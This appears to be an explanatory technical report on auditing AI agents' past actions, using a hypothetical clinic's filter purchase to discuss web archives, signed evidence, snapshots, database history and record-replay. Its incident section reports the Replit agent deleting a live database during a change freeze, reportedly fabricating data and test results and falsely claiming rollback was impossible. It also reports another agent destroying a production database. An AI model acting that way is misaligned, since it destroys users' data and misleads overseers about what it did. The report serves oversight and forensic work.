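A reviewer can often detect this by checking the dates of the individual parts. The 2014 framework uses three kinds of evidence: when the archive captured each part, the last-changed date in the server's header, and whether two captures of the part are identical. Suppose the archive captured A's stock file on 20 April. If the header gives 1 February as the last change, the same file was in place on 3 March. If it gives 10 April, the file is too new to be evidence about March. If there is no such header, the reviewer can compare captures from before and after 3 March. Identical copies suggest that the file stayed the same throughout, though A could have changed it and changed it back.

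Someone can also deliberately change what an archived page shows. Lerner, Kohno and Roesner demonstrated this in *Rewriting History* (2017), using an archived copy of the Reuters home page from 2011. The page loaded some content from another domain, whose registration had since lapsed. They bought the domain and used it to replace a headline and pictures for everyone who viewed the archived copy, without changing the archive's stored files. The Wayback Machine has since blocked many such attacks and now shows users how the dates of a page's parts compare with the date of the snapshot.

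Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025), in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, found that archives are still vulnerable to manipulation by a site's owner, who could alter what all eight of the archives they tested displayed. Owners could recognise an archive's visits and send it different content from what customers received. In seven of the eight, they could also change how a page looked after the archive had saved it. It's hard to imagine a supplier doing this over 40 filters, but A owns the page and is a party to the dispute, so its archived page isn't fully independent evidence.

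A reviewer who relies on a public web archive does better to ask for the original stored files than to compare hashes of the pages it displays. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. But archives rewrite links and scripts so that old pages work at a new address, so a copy that nobody has tampered with can produce a different hash from one viewing to the next. Aturban, Klein and Van de Sompel therefore reject the method for public archives in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*.

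US courts have generally accepted archived pages when someone can explain how the archive produced them. In *United States v. Bansal* (2011), a federal appeals court approved the use of Wayback Machine pages after a witness testified about how the archive works. In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), another appeals court held that a trial judge was wrong to accept an archived copy of an auction's terms as beyond reasonable dispute. Lerner and colleagues advise anyone relying on an archived page to consult an expert. After a court admits a page as evidence, the other side can still argue that it is inaccurate.

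### Pages that depend on the visitor

Since A may tailor its page to the visitor, an archived copy showing "in stock" wouldn't contradict the agent's transcript, even if both dated from the same minute. An archive's software visits as an anonymous user, often from another country. If A runs two warehouses, the clinic's agent may have been logged in with a delivery address near the one that had run out. Public archives also rarely have copies of pages that require a login, so they help little with negotiated prices or stock reserved for particular customers.

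A saved copy of the agent's request helps a reviewer work out what the website showed the agent, because it includes the cookies, language and browser type that the server received. The response may also include a Vary header, which lists the parts of the request that can change the content. The header isn't conclusive, since sites can tailor pages to an account or location without declaring it.

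If nobody saved the request, the reviewer can open A's page in May from two regions, both logged in and logged out. If the stock notices differ, A tailors them now and plausibly did so in March. If they match, the reviewer learns less, because both warehouses may be full.

The company that supplies the agent might have better evidence. Other customers' agents may have opened the same page that morning, and the company could check their transcripts if its contracts allow. An "out of stock" notice in another local customer's transcript would support the clinic, but it wouldn't rule out a conversion error, because agents on the same scaffold would all make the same mistake.

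### Evidence the supplier can't disown

A could also accuse the clinic of inventing the notice. The clinic controls its own logs, so a saved page or transcript is only as credible as the clinic. A digital signature from A would be much harder to dispute. The signer uses a secret key to calculate a code from a message, and anyone can check the code with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly that message. The reviewer still has to trust that the key belongs to A and that nobody stole it, and the signed message could still be false.

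Some payment systems for agents already use signatures. The first version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, relies on signed authorisations called mandates. When a person is present to approve a purchase, the merchant signs a cart listing the goods and the price, and the buyer signs to accept it. When the agent will shop alone, the buyer signs an intent mandate in advance, describing what the agent may buy and within what limits.

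In the filter case, a cart signed by B would prove that B had offered 40 filters at €31 each. An intent mandate signed by the clinic's manager would prove what the agent was allowed to buy. Neither would prove what stock notice A's site displayed, because the agent never reached a cart there. This gap is a problem for auditors because the justification for buying from B depends on A not having made an offer.

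A could fill the gap by signing its stock notices. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, lets a server sign its responses. The agent would save A's signed "out of stock" reply with the order, and A could hardly deny in May that the reply was its own. But A would have to set this up, and a supplier gains little from giving customers proof of its own shortages.

TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a browser's address bar, doesn't provide such proof by itself. When the browser connects, A's server uses its secret key to prove its identity. The browser and the server then agree on temporary keys that protect everything they send each other. A recording of the encrypted session wouldn't convince anyone who doubted the clinic, because the clinic's browser has those keys and the clinic could use them to fake an "out of stock" response that passed every check.

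TLSNotary, an open-source project, addresses this by involving a third party, called a notary, while the connection is open. The clinic's browser and the notary each hold only part of the temporary keys, and they do the calculations together without revealing their parts to each other. A's server needs no changes and treats the connection as normal. When the response arrives, the clinic commits to the encrypted version, for example by giving the notary a hash of it. After that, the clinic can't substitute a fake, so it can safely obtain what it needs to check the response without the notary.

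Such a proof shows that A's server sent particular text over that connection. The reviewer must trust that the notary wasn't colluding with the clinic and that the certificate identifying A's server was genuine. The proof doesn't show whether A really was out of filters, how the page looked on screen, or what the scaffold passed on to the model. The clinic can choose which parts of the response to reveal, for example to keep its login details private, so the reviewer needs to see enough of the page to be sure that "out of stock" referred to the filters and not to another product.

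Nobody can produce a TLS proof in May for a page the agent loaded in March, so the clinic would have to run the notary during every visit that might later matter. That would be excessive for a €120 dispute. The saved responses, the context and an archive copy the agent requested at the time would probably be enough. TLS proofs make more sense for large orders, where the supplier would have a strong motive to deny what its page showed.

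## How can the earlier state of databases, files and machines be recovered?

The clinic can't make A keep old versions of its web pages, but it controls its own inventory table and, in many set-ups, the machine its agent runs on. If the clinic saved copies of both on 3 March, a reviewer in May can look up that day's filter count instead of guessing it from later figures.

### Copying only what changes

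Copying a whole disk is slow, and files may change during the copy, so the result can mix earlier and later data. A copy-on-write snapshot avoids both problems by copying data only when it changes.

A disk stores files in small blocks, often of 4 kilobytes, and the file system keeps an index of which blocks make up each file. Suppose the inventory fills 1,000 blocks, and block 17 contains the filter count of 8. To take a snapshot, the file system saves the current index and stops overwriting the 1,000 blocks, without copying any inventory data. When B delivers 40 filters and the count rises to 48, the file system writes a new version of block 17 in free space and points the live index to it. The snapshot's index still points to the old block, with its count of 8, and both indexes share the other 999 blocks. Taking the snapshot is therefore almost instant, and the space it needs grows only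 with later changes.

The software company fn2 uses this method to give each preview of its product a separate copy of a database. fn2's *forking postgres in 300ms* reports that nine copies running at once took up 454 megabytes of disk in total.

Tools for agents often apply the same idea to whole files with an overlay, which places a writable layer on top of a read-only base. Turso, a database company, explains that in its overlay for agents, a read checks the writable layer first and then the base. A write copies the file into the writable layer and changes it there, and a deletion adds a marker that hides the file without changing the original.

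An overlay is a true snapshot only if nobody changes the base. The documentation for Agent Harbor, another tool of this kind, warns that in the tool's default mode an agent may see later changes to files it hasn't yet opened. A reviewer examining what looked like the file system from March could then find a price list from April.

A copy-on-write snapshot isn't a backup, because it shares its unchanged blocks with the live disk. If the disk fails, the clinic loses both.

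### Saving a machine's memory

A snapshot of the files omits anything that programs held only in memory, such as a half-completed order form in the agent's browser. A log of the run may omit it too. *Your Agents Need a Save Button* (Tahir, 2026) points out that a log of tool calls and results doesn't necessarily preserve the variables, files and code that produced them.

The Linux tool CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) saves a running program's memory, threads and list of open files to disk, and can later restart the program from the same point. A virtual-machine snapshot saves the memory of an entire simulated computer, including its operating system. Several companies run agents in microVMs, which are small virtual machines that start quickly.

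In 2026 researchers made such checkpoints much faster, mainly so that agents can try several approaches and back out of those that fail. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, found that from one step of a coding agent's work to the next, only about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the memory changed. Their system, DeltaBox, saves just the changes. At each checkpoint it starts a new writable layer for files and keeps a frozen copy of the running program, which shares all unchanged memory with the original. They compared it with other methods on the same kind of coding task:

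| Method | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| E2B (microVM) | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox (microVM) | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| CRIU plus a copy of the files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| DeltaBox | 11 ms | 2 ms |

*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time needed to duplicate a running chip-design program from 86.5 seconds to 1.03 seconds. The duplicates used 31–72% less memory than separate copies would have, because they shared unchanged data. A reviewer could use this method to experiment on a duplicate of the March machine and keep the original intact.

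None of these methods saves the state of the remote computer at the other end of a network connection. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes using CRIU to save agents' browsers, including the working data of each page's scripts. Restoring a browser closes its network connections, so it must reconnect to websites as they are now. The researchers compared what the agent could see before and after restoration, but they caution that a match doesn't prove the two states are identical.

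A checkpoint of the clinic's machine also wouldn't contain the provider's model, and restoring the checkpoint wouldn't cancel an order that B had already received. The reviewer should disconnect the machine from the network before restoring it, so that the agent can't repeat the order.

### What was true and what the database said

Some databases keep their old values. Neon, which supplies databases for apps built with the coding service Replit, typically keeps every change for up to seven days and can open a copy of a database as it was at any moment in that period. With a seven-day limit, the clinic would have had until 10 March to look up the count its agent read.

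Even a complete history can mislead if it has only one date for each value. Suppose 30 filters arrived on 2 March, but a clerk didn't enter them until 4 March. When the agent read the table on 3 March, it found a count of 8, although there were 38 filters on the shelf. Valid time is the period when a fact was true in the world, and transaction time is the period when the database held it as its current record. A database that tracks both would contain these rows on 5 March, before B's delivery:

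| Filters | True from | True until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27 February | no end date | 27 February | 4 March |
| 8 | 27 February | 2 March | 4 March | still current |
| 38 | 2 March | no end date | 4 March | still current |

The reviewer queries the records as they stood on 3 March and finds that the agent read a count of 8 filters for that day. The corrected records show that 38 were actually on the shelf. The count of 8 supports the agent's decision to buy filters, even though the clinic probably didn't need them.

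If the database recorded only valid time, the correction would have replaced the 8 with 38 for 3 March, and the agent would look careless. If it recorded only transaction time, the history would show the count changing from 8 to 38 on 4 March, and the reviewer couldn't tell whether the delivery came before or after the order.

Event sourcing can also recover both what the system showed when the agent looked and what had happened by then. The system keeps a permanent list of events, such as "counted 8" and "received 30", and calculates the total from them instead of overwriting a stored total. If each event includes the dates it happened and was entered, the reviewer can add up the events entered by the time the agent looked and get 8, or those that had happened by then and get 38. The list also shows whether a rise of 30 was a delivery or the correction of a miscount, which a snapshot wouldn't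 show.

The method fails if staff can change the total without creating an event. It also depends on the program that adds up the events. If the March version left out filters reserved for surgery and the May version includes them, a reviewer using the May version would calculate a total that nobody saw in March. The clinic therefore has to keep the old program as well as the events.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a more limited history to an ordinary database. The software sits between the agent and the database and saves the original rows whenever the agent changes or deletes them. The database makes the change and saves the old rows in a single operation, so neither can happen without the other. Planarian is designed to undo mistakes, but the saved rows would also show a reviewer what the agent had overwritten. On 50 database tasks, saving rows and taking repeated snapshots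 of the agent's machine together added 3% to the completion time. Planarian wouldn't record the clerk's entry on 4 March, because changes by staff don't pass through it.

### Snapshots that don't fit together

Suppose the clinic keeps purchasing and inventory in separate systems. The agent places its order at 10:14, and the purchasing system sends the inventory system a message that 40 filters are on order. If the clinic saved a snapshot of the purchasing system at 10:10 and one of the inventory system at 10:20, the two together show 40 filters on order but no purchase order for them, a state that never existed. A reviewer who mistook this for the state just before the purchase could conclude that the agent ordered 40 filters when 40 were already on their way.

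A consistent cut is a set of snapshots, one from each system, in which every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent. It may include messages that have been sent but not yet received. If the clinic had saved inventory at 10:10 and purchasing at 10:20, the snapshots would show the order without the matching note in the inventory. A slow message could have produced the same state, so the cut is consistent, provided that the clinic also records the message as in transit.

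In 1985 K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport showed how to take a consistent cut without stopping the systems or synchronising their clocks. Their method requires all messages from one system to another to arrive in the order they were sent. Any system can start by saving its own state and then immediately sending a message called a marker to every system it sends messages to. When a system receives its first marker, it saves its own state before handling anything else, and sends out its own markers. It then records any messages that arrive from each other system before that system's marker, since these were in transit.

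If the purchasing system saves its state before the agent places the order, it sends its marker before the message about the 40 filters. The inventory system must then save its state before it reads that message, so its snapshot can't include filters from an order missing from the purchasing snapshot.

Every system has to take part, though, and A and B have no reason to send markers to the clinic. Planarian deals with outside services by pausing the agent. It waits for calls in progress to finish, blocks new ones, freezes the agent's machine, saves its memory and files, and notes the agent's position in the list of remote calls. If any step fails, it treats the snapshot as invalid. Guo and colleagues guarantee consistency only when nobody else changes the remote data the agent can see. The clinic's staff change the stock count all day, so the guarantee wouldn't hold.

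### When to take a snapshot

The simplest approach is to take snapshots on a timer, but a snapshot from 2:00 would be more than eight hours old when the agent placed its order at 10:14. Taking one after a set number of steps keeps the gaps shorter when the agent is busy. Inspect, the testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets users save a run every three steps, for example, so that a test can resume after a crash.

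A snapshot before each action that the agent can't undo is more useful for auditing, because people are likely to question those actions later. At the clinic, it would preserve the low stock count before B's delivery replaced it. The scaffold must recognise such actions, which is easy with a "place order" tool and much harder with a tool that runs any command the model writes. The state may also change between the agent's reading and its action. If the clerk had entered the 30 filters at 10:10, a snapshot at 10:14 would show 38, and only the transcript would show the 8 that the agent had read a few minutes earlier.

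By the time an alert arrives, it is too late to preserve what a decision was based on, especially if the alert is a complaint made two months later. Saving the machine's memory can still be worthwhile while an attack or a runaway deletion is in progress.

To save space, some systems skip steps that change nothing. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Crab* that saving everything at every step adds too much overhead, while saving only the conversation misses the agent's effects on the machine. Daytona, which provides machines for agents, describes a 100-step run by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Crab saved the full state eight times and the files alone five times, and skipped the other 87 steps because recovery didn't require them. But a skipped step might be the most important one for an auditor. For example, looking up a stock count changes nothing on the machine, but it can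 be the reason an agent places an order.

The amount of storage needed depends mainly on whether the clinic saves memory. Suppose its agent's machine has 20 gigabytes of files and 2 gigabytes of memory, the agent takes 50 steps to place an order, and the state changes at the average rates Dong and colleagues measured. Saving everything at each step would take 50 × 22, or 1,100 gigabytes. Each step changes about 245 megabytes, so saving one full copy followed by 49 sets of changes would take about 34 gigabytes.

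Memory takes up 244 of each 245 megabytes, and files take up the other 1. If the clinic saved just the files, once before each order, 250 orders a year would add at most about 12.5 gigabytes to the original 20. An agent that browses the web may change more files than a coding agent, but the clinic could still store a file snapshot for every order.

### When the agent deletes the evidence

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent. During a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *ai coding tool replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* adds that the agent reportedly produced fake data and test results, and delayed the recovery by wrongly claiming that rollback was impossible.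 After an incident like this, a reviewer should ask the hosting company what copies exist rather than rely on the agent's account, and check surviving records against an older copy before trusting them.

In February 2026 another agent deleted a database and its snapshots, as Alexey Grigorev recounts in AI Incident Database's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026). He was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent advised him to keep the website separate from the course platform DataTalks.Club, but he put both on one set-up to save perhaps $5–10 a month. The set-up relied on Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems and lists what it manages in a "state file".

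Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform ran as if nothing existed and began creating duplicates. He stopped it and told the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from the old computer, and the agent replaced the current state file with the original from the archive. The agent then ran Terraform's "destroy" command, explaining that this would be cleaner than its previous method. But the original file listed the real course platform, so the command deleted the platform, along with two and a half years of students' work.

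The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* lists the automated snapshots among the losses. Grigorev could see a log entry for the latest nightly backup but couldn't open the backup itself. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that didn't appear in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, recovering 1,943,200 rows in one table alone.

Whether the agent was justified in running "destroy" depends on which state file was in place and what the agent had read of it. With the newer file, the command would have been a reasonable way to remove duplicates. A snapshot of the small state file, taken just before the command ran, would show which version Terraform used, but not whether the agent had permission. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, notes that in both the Replit and DataTalks.Club cases the deletion is documented, but no single record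 shows under what authority the agent carried it out.

Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, in storage that retains earlier versions of deleted files. He had never fully tested restoring a backup, so every night software now restores the latest one to a working database and runs a query on it. He also switched on deletion protection, but he points out that someone can switch it off from the command line. An agent with his credentials could also switch it off.

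The clinic would be safer keeping its copies in a separate account. The agent's credentials could allow it to add snapshots there, but shouldn't allow it to change or delete any.

People repairing the damage can destroy evidence too. If they roll a machine back to an hour before a mistake, they lose the files that show how the mistake happened, so they should save the damaged state first. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, keeps the audit log separate from the state that it restores. After a rollback, the log still has its record of the agent's exchanges with people and models and its effects on outside systems.

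## Can a run be replayed from its record?

A snapshot preserves a machine's state at one instant, but a reviewer may also need to see how the agent's software got from one state to the next. Record-replay makes this possible. A recorder logs every outside input while a program runs, and the program can later repeat the run by reading the same inputs from the log. The log holds what A's page and the inventory table returned on 3 March, so it doesn't matter that both have changed since.

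### Repeating an ordinary program

Record-replay works because computers mostly do the same thing when they start from the same state and receive the same data. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes the general method. Engineers draw a boundary around part of the system and log everything that crosses into it, along with the outcome of anything inside it that depends on chance, such as the order in which parallel tasks run. They then rerun that part using the logged values. If the log is complete, every step comes out the same.

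Systems differ mainly in where they put the boundary around what they replay. *ReVirt* (Dunlap, King and colleagues, 2002) put it around a whole virtual machine so that investigators could study break-ins. Logging added 0–8% to running time, and several months of logs fitted on one disk. Running programs inside the virtual machine slowed them more, by 13–58% for work that relied heavily on the operating system.

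Devecsery, Chow and colleagues built Arnold (*Eidetic Systems*, 2014), which can replay a few programs without replaying the entire machine. After using it on their own workstations for several weeks, they estimated that a 4-terabyte drive would hold at least four years of logs, which is at most about 2.7 gigabytes a day. Recording slowed almost all the work they measured by less than 8%.

rr, a tool O'Callahan and colleagues developed at Mozilla, records at the boundary between a program and the operating system. When Firefox asks the operating system to read a file, rr logs the data that comes back. During replay, it copies the logged data into the program's memory instead of reading the file again. It runs only one thread of a program at a time, so the timing of parallel threads can't change the result. For programs that do little in parallel, recording and replay each take less than twice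 as long as a normal run.

An agent's model usually runs on the provider's computers, where the clinic can't record anything. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore treats the model as outside the system being replayed and logs its replies like any other input. A replay reruns only the scaffold, which is ordinary software.

### The method for agents

While the agent works, a recorder intercepts every model call and tool call, and every time the scaffold reads the clock or draws a random number. It stores each answer under a key that identifies the request. For the filter purchase, a simplified log would look like this:

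| Entry | Request from the scaffold | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the clock | 3 March, 10:03 |
| 2 | Model call: instructions and date | "Look up filters" |
| 3 | Look up filters in the inventory | 8 |
| 4 | Model call: everything so far | "Open A's page" |
| 5 | Load A's page | €28, out of stock |
| 6 | Model call: everything so far | "Open B's page" |
| 7 | Load B's page | €31, in stock |
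| 8 | Model call: everything so far | "Order 40 from B" |
| 9 | Order 40 filters from B | Accepted |

To replay the run, the reviewer starts the March version of the scaffold from the same files and settings, with the network blocked. Each time the scaffold makes a request, the replay software works out the request's key, finds the matching entry and returns the stored answer. If no entry matches, the software stops.

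The key is often a hash of the request. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes one such system, which puts each request into a standard form before hashing it because two requests for the same thing can differ in trivial ways, such as a time stamp. Mudasiru's replay tool, agrepl, similarly sorts differences between HTTP headers into noise and meaningful changes. But software that ignores too much can return the wrong answer. If it ignored the delivery address, it would treat requests about A's two warehouses as identical.

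A hash of the request's content also isn't enough when the agent makes the same request twice, since A's page might say "checking availability" the first time and "out of stock" the second. Chawla and Koul handle this in Chronicle by counting the calls to each tool. The third call to a tool gets the third stored answer, and replay fails if the number of calls differs from the recording. Counting alone misses a change of order, because the counts would still match if the scaffold called tool X before tool Y in March and Y before X in the replay. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) requires the replay software to check both the position and the content of each request.

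It lists three other conditions for a reliable replay. The task, starting state, code and settings must be the same; the scaffold must always respond the same way to the same inputs; and the log must contain every outside input and scheduling decision that affects the agent's state. Under these conditions, the replay reproduces the messages, decisions and order of events, but not physical details such as network delays.

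Stopping at the first mismatch matters because everything after it belongs to a run that never took place. Suppose the reviewer mistakenly uses the May version of the scaffold, which cuts web pages off at a shorter length. Entries 1 to 5 match, but the model call in entry 6 now contains less of A's page, so its key is different and the replay stops there, showing the reviewer where to look. If the software had called a live model to fill the gap, the result would have mixed the March record with new output produced using the May scaffold.

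*The Log is the Agent* offers strict and permissive replay modes. If code reads the clock directly instead of through the recorder, the permissive replay still passes, but the strict replay fails and identifies the event responsible.

### Keeping a replay away from live services

In a replay of the filter purchase, the answer to the call in entry 9 must come from the log, or B will receive a second order. ZenML's guide to its replay tool Kitaru, *Replay a failure and fork it*, warns that the tool sends such calls to live services by default, so replaying a refund "refunds the card again". To prevent this, the user has to choose a setting that uses only recorded answers and makes the replay fail if an answer is missing.

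The guide also warns that after a network fault, a user may not know that Kitaru has already created a replay, and may create a second by trying again. If the replays use live tools, a customer could receive three refunds, one from the original run and one from each replay. Resending an email is no safer, because it can't be taken back and the recipient may act on it.

Intercepting the calls should prevent all this, but interception can fail. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) tested a recorder on ten runs of an agent that decides whether software is ready for release. In replay mode, the recorder serves the model's stored replies, and none of the ten replays called a live model. But only two finished within 300 seconds. The other eight were waiting for real servers because the recorder had stored replies for the tools but never used them, so the tool calls went out over the network.

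The replay's report made this worse by counting those tool calls as served from the log. A reviewer who trusted it would have believed that the replay hadn't touched any outside systems. NovaFabric does have a safeguard for tools that change things, which sorts them into six classes by their possible effects and replaces any tool above the permitted class with a harmless stand-in. That limits the damage, but the stand-in doesn't return the answer the agent received in the original run.

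In October 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili described a later release that returns stored results for many tools and stops if the replay diverges from the record, but hadn't yet repeated the tests with it. Whichever replay tool the clinic uses, its reviewer should disconnect the machine before starting, as when restoring a snapshot, and remove any passwords that still work.

### What counts as a faithful replay

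Published success rates for agent replay are hard to compare because researchers have checked different things. Mudasiru tested the replay tool agrepl on five workloads and reports a fidelity of 1.0 across 250 replays, meaning that agrepl returned the network traffic it had recorded. Each step took 98.3% less time at the median because the replay didn't have to wait for a model or a website. Taiwrash, in the tool's code repository, *agrepl*, describes the approach as "Replay is a lookup, not a re-execution", but this is true only of outside calls, because the agent's own program runs again. Because agrepl records at the network, a perfect score doesn't show that other inputs were the same, such as a local file that has since changed.

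Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six recorded failures. In one, an agent was asked to trade about $1,000 of stock, but its tool sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Chronicle replayed all six failures 20 times without any divergence or model calls. The original runs used fixed stand-ins instead of a real model, so the test shows that the replay mechanism works, but not how well it would work on recordings of a real provider's model. Recording took only 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per call.

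Chronicle can also run chosen parts of the agent live while everything else comes from the log. For each of six failures, Chawla and Koul served the model's first reply from the log, then ran the faulty tool and the rest of the agent live. They did this with the original tool and then with a version that had a safety check. In all six cases, the test failed with the original tool and passed with the safer one. When they served every answer from the log, the two versions gave the same result, because a replay doesn't run the code of a component whose answers come from the log and so can't test it.

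In the clinic's case, if the log holds both A's original server response and the text that reached the model, the reviewer can run only the March page converter live, on the saved response, to see whether it picked up a hidden "out of stock" label. The reviewer should first check that an unchanged replay reproduces the original run. If it doesn't, ZenML's guide advises stopping, because the reviewer couldn't attribute any difference to the change.

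Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, applied a stricter test to all 71 failed runs in an archive of AppWorld runs. AppWorld is a simulated world of phone, music, payment and other apps in which agents work by writing code. They ran the recorded code from each run in a fresh copy of the simulation, without calling a model. A replay passed if it twice produced the same printed text, database changes and verdict from AppWorld's automatic checks as the original run.

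With the archive's stated settings, 42 of the 71 passed. Liu and Lu then reset the random-number generator before every interaction, and 68 passed. Such a generator produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value called a seed. If a replay draws one number too many or too few, every later number is wrong. Frequent resets keep such errors from building up. The number of passes also depended on what had to match:

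| What had to match | Stated settings | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Text, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Most of the gap between 42 and 68 came from differences in the text. In 25 runs the replay printed different expiry details for login tokens (the codes that keep a user logged in), but the databases and verdict still matched in at least 24 of these. Four other runs produced the right text and verdict but left different data in the databases. One run was too slow to finish.

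The right comparison between a replay and its record depends on what the reviewer wants to know. A matching verdict is enough to learn whether an agent's code left a task undone. If a live model will continue from the replayed state, the text must match too, since the model could react to a difference.

Even the strictest comparison missed differences between reconstructions. Liu and Lu found a run whose two reconstructions, one with resets and one without, passed every check and had identical databases. When they sent each the same request for a password-reset code, the resulting records differed because the two random-number generators had reached different points. In another test, a program logged out and then reused an earlier login token. One reconstruction accepted the token and changed a playlist, while the other refused it. A reviewer who wants to continue a run past its recorded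 end therefore can't assume that a faithful replay has restored everything that matters. Liu and Lu also added the resets themselves, so the higher pass rate isn't evidence of how the original software drew its random numbers.

### Asking the model again

A replay takes the model's replies from the log. A reviewer might instead send the March context to the same model and see whether it chooses B again, but the model may answer identical text differently.

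A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply.

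Sending a model the same prompt again often doesn't reproduce the original reply, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which an open model, Qwen3-235B, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

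A replayed run can differ from the original because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A provider's server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of its additions. The model's probabilities therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one ranks higher, and everything written afterwards may differ.

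Even a small chance of a different result at each step adds up over a long run. If each of 50 steps independently had a 99% chance of coming out the same, the whole run would repeat only about 61% of the time.

Thinking Machines Lab's fix is to make the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 replies were identical. The fix also slowed the server. On a smaller model, it lengthened a test from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that building the fix into SGLang, a widely used program for running models, reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. SGLang also lets users set a seed, which makes replies repeatable at temperatures above zero. At that point, SGLang's version of the fix did not support models that split their work among specialised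 parts, or larger set-ups that spread one model over many chips. Many of the biggest models need one or both.

The fix has to be in place when the agent acts, so it can't help with a March run on an ordinary server. Even with the fix, different hardware or software can give different numbers. Customers of commercial providers may have even less control, since some leading models don't accept a temperature setting, according to *Causal Agent Replay*. The paper found exact repeats only with a model that ran locally and handled one request at a time with a fixed seed.

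The provider may also have retired the model or changed it without telling anyone. Auditors can then still replay the log, because that needs only the stored replies, but they can't ask the March model new questions. While the model is available, they can query it many times, with or without edits to the transcript. This can show how readily it chooses B and help test its motives, although every answer is a new reply rather than the one that led to the order.

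### Which model answered in March?

A transcript usually names the model, but only as the provider reported it. Companies that resell access to models can save money by quietly serving a smaller or older one, or by quantizing the named model, which means storing its weights (the numbers learned in training) with fewer digits. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues of 31 commercial services offering Llama models. The outputs of 11 were statistically incompatible with the weights published by Meta, the developer.

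*DiFR* (2025) describes a way to check a stored reply against a trusted copy of the model. The checker gives the copy the same context and seed, and compares its choice at each step with the token in the transcript. Rounding causes occasional mismatches even when the server ran the correct model, but an altered model causes more. With 300 tokens of output, the test separated normal models from heavily quantized ones almost perfectly. A variant needs only two tokens, but the provider has to save a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations when generating the reply.

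To use the main test in May, the clinic would need the March weights and the seed, both of which it could have kept if the model were open. If the model is closed, only the provider can run the test, even though the provider's claims are the ones being checked.

Other methods need nothing from the provider. *One Token Is Enough* describes a method that sends a model the same everyday question many times and uses the spread of its one-word answers as a fingerprint. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a similar audit, IRIS, which prompts for random output. Ordinary text is much less useful for identification. A standard classifier correctly identified which of nine providers had written a passage 13% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The clinic therefore can't expect to identify the provider's set-up from the purchase transcript alone.

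These fingerprints identify whatever is running when someone asks the questions, which in May might no longer be the March model. The clinic could prepare for this by asking the fingerprint questions regularly and storing the answers. If the answers changed between March and May, the reviewer would know that a new reply came from a different model or set-up.

### What a successful replay proves

If the clinic's replay runs through all nine entries without a mismatch, the reviewer knows that the March scaffold, given these stored answers, would send B an order for 40 filters. The replay can show whether a mistake was in the model's reply or in the software around it. If the model's reply had specified 4 filters and the scaffold had sent an order for 40, the replay would repeat the error, and an engineer could find the line of code responsible.

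The replay can't show whether choosing B was sensible. "Order 40 from B" is one of the stored answers, so the replay never tests the model's choice, just as Chawla and Koul's full replays never tested the faulty tool. Even if a live model made the same decision every time, that wouldn't show the decision was sensible. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili, *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) found no detectable link between how consistently agents decided and how accurate they were over thousands of runs.

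A replay also doesn't show that the inputs were true. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes replay fidelity as internal consistency, which does not establish anything about the outside world. If A's page was wrong about the stock on 3 March, the log contains the wrong notice and a replay reproduces it exactly.

Replay offers some protection against a forged log. If someone at the clinic changed entry 5 from "in stock" to "out of stock", the model call produced at entry 6 during replay would no longer match the recorded one, and the replay would stop. But if the forger also recalculated the keys of the later model calls, the replay would finish without a mismatch. Preventing this requires a log that nobody can alter without being detected.

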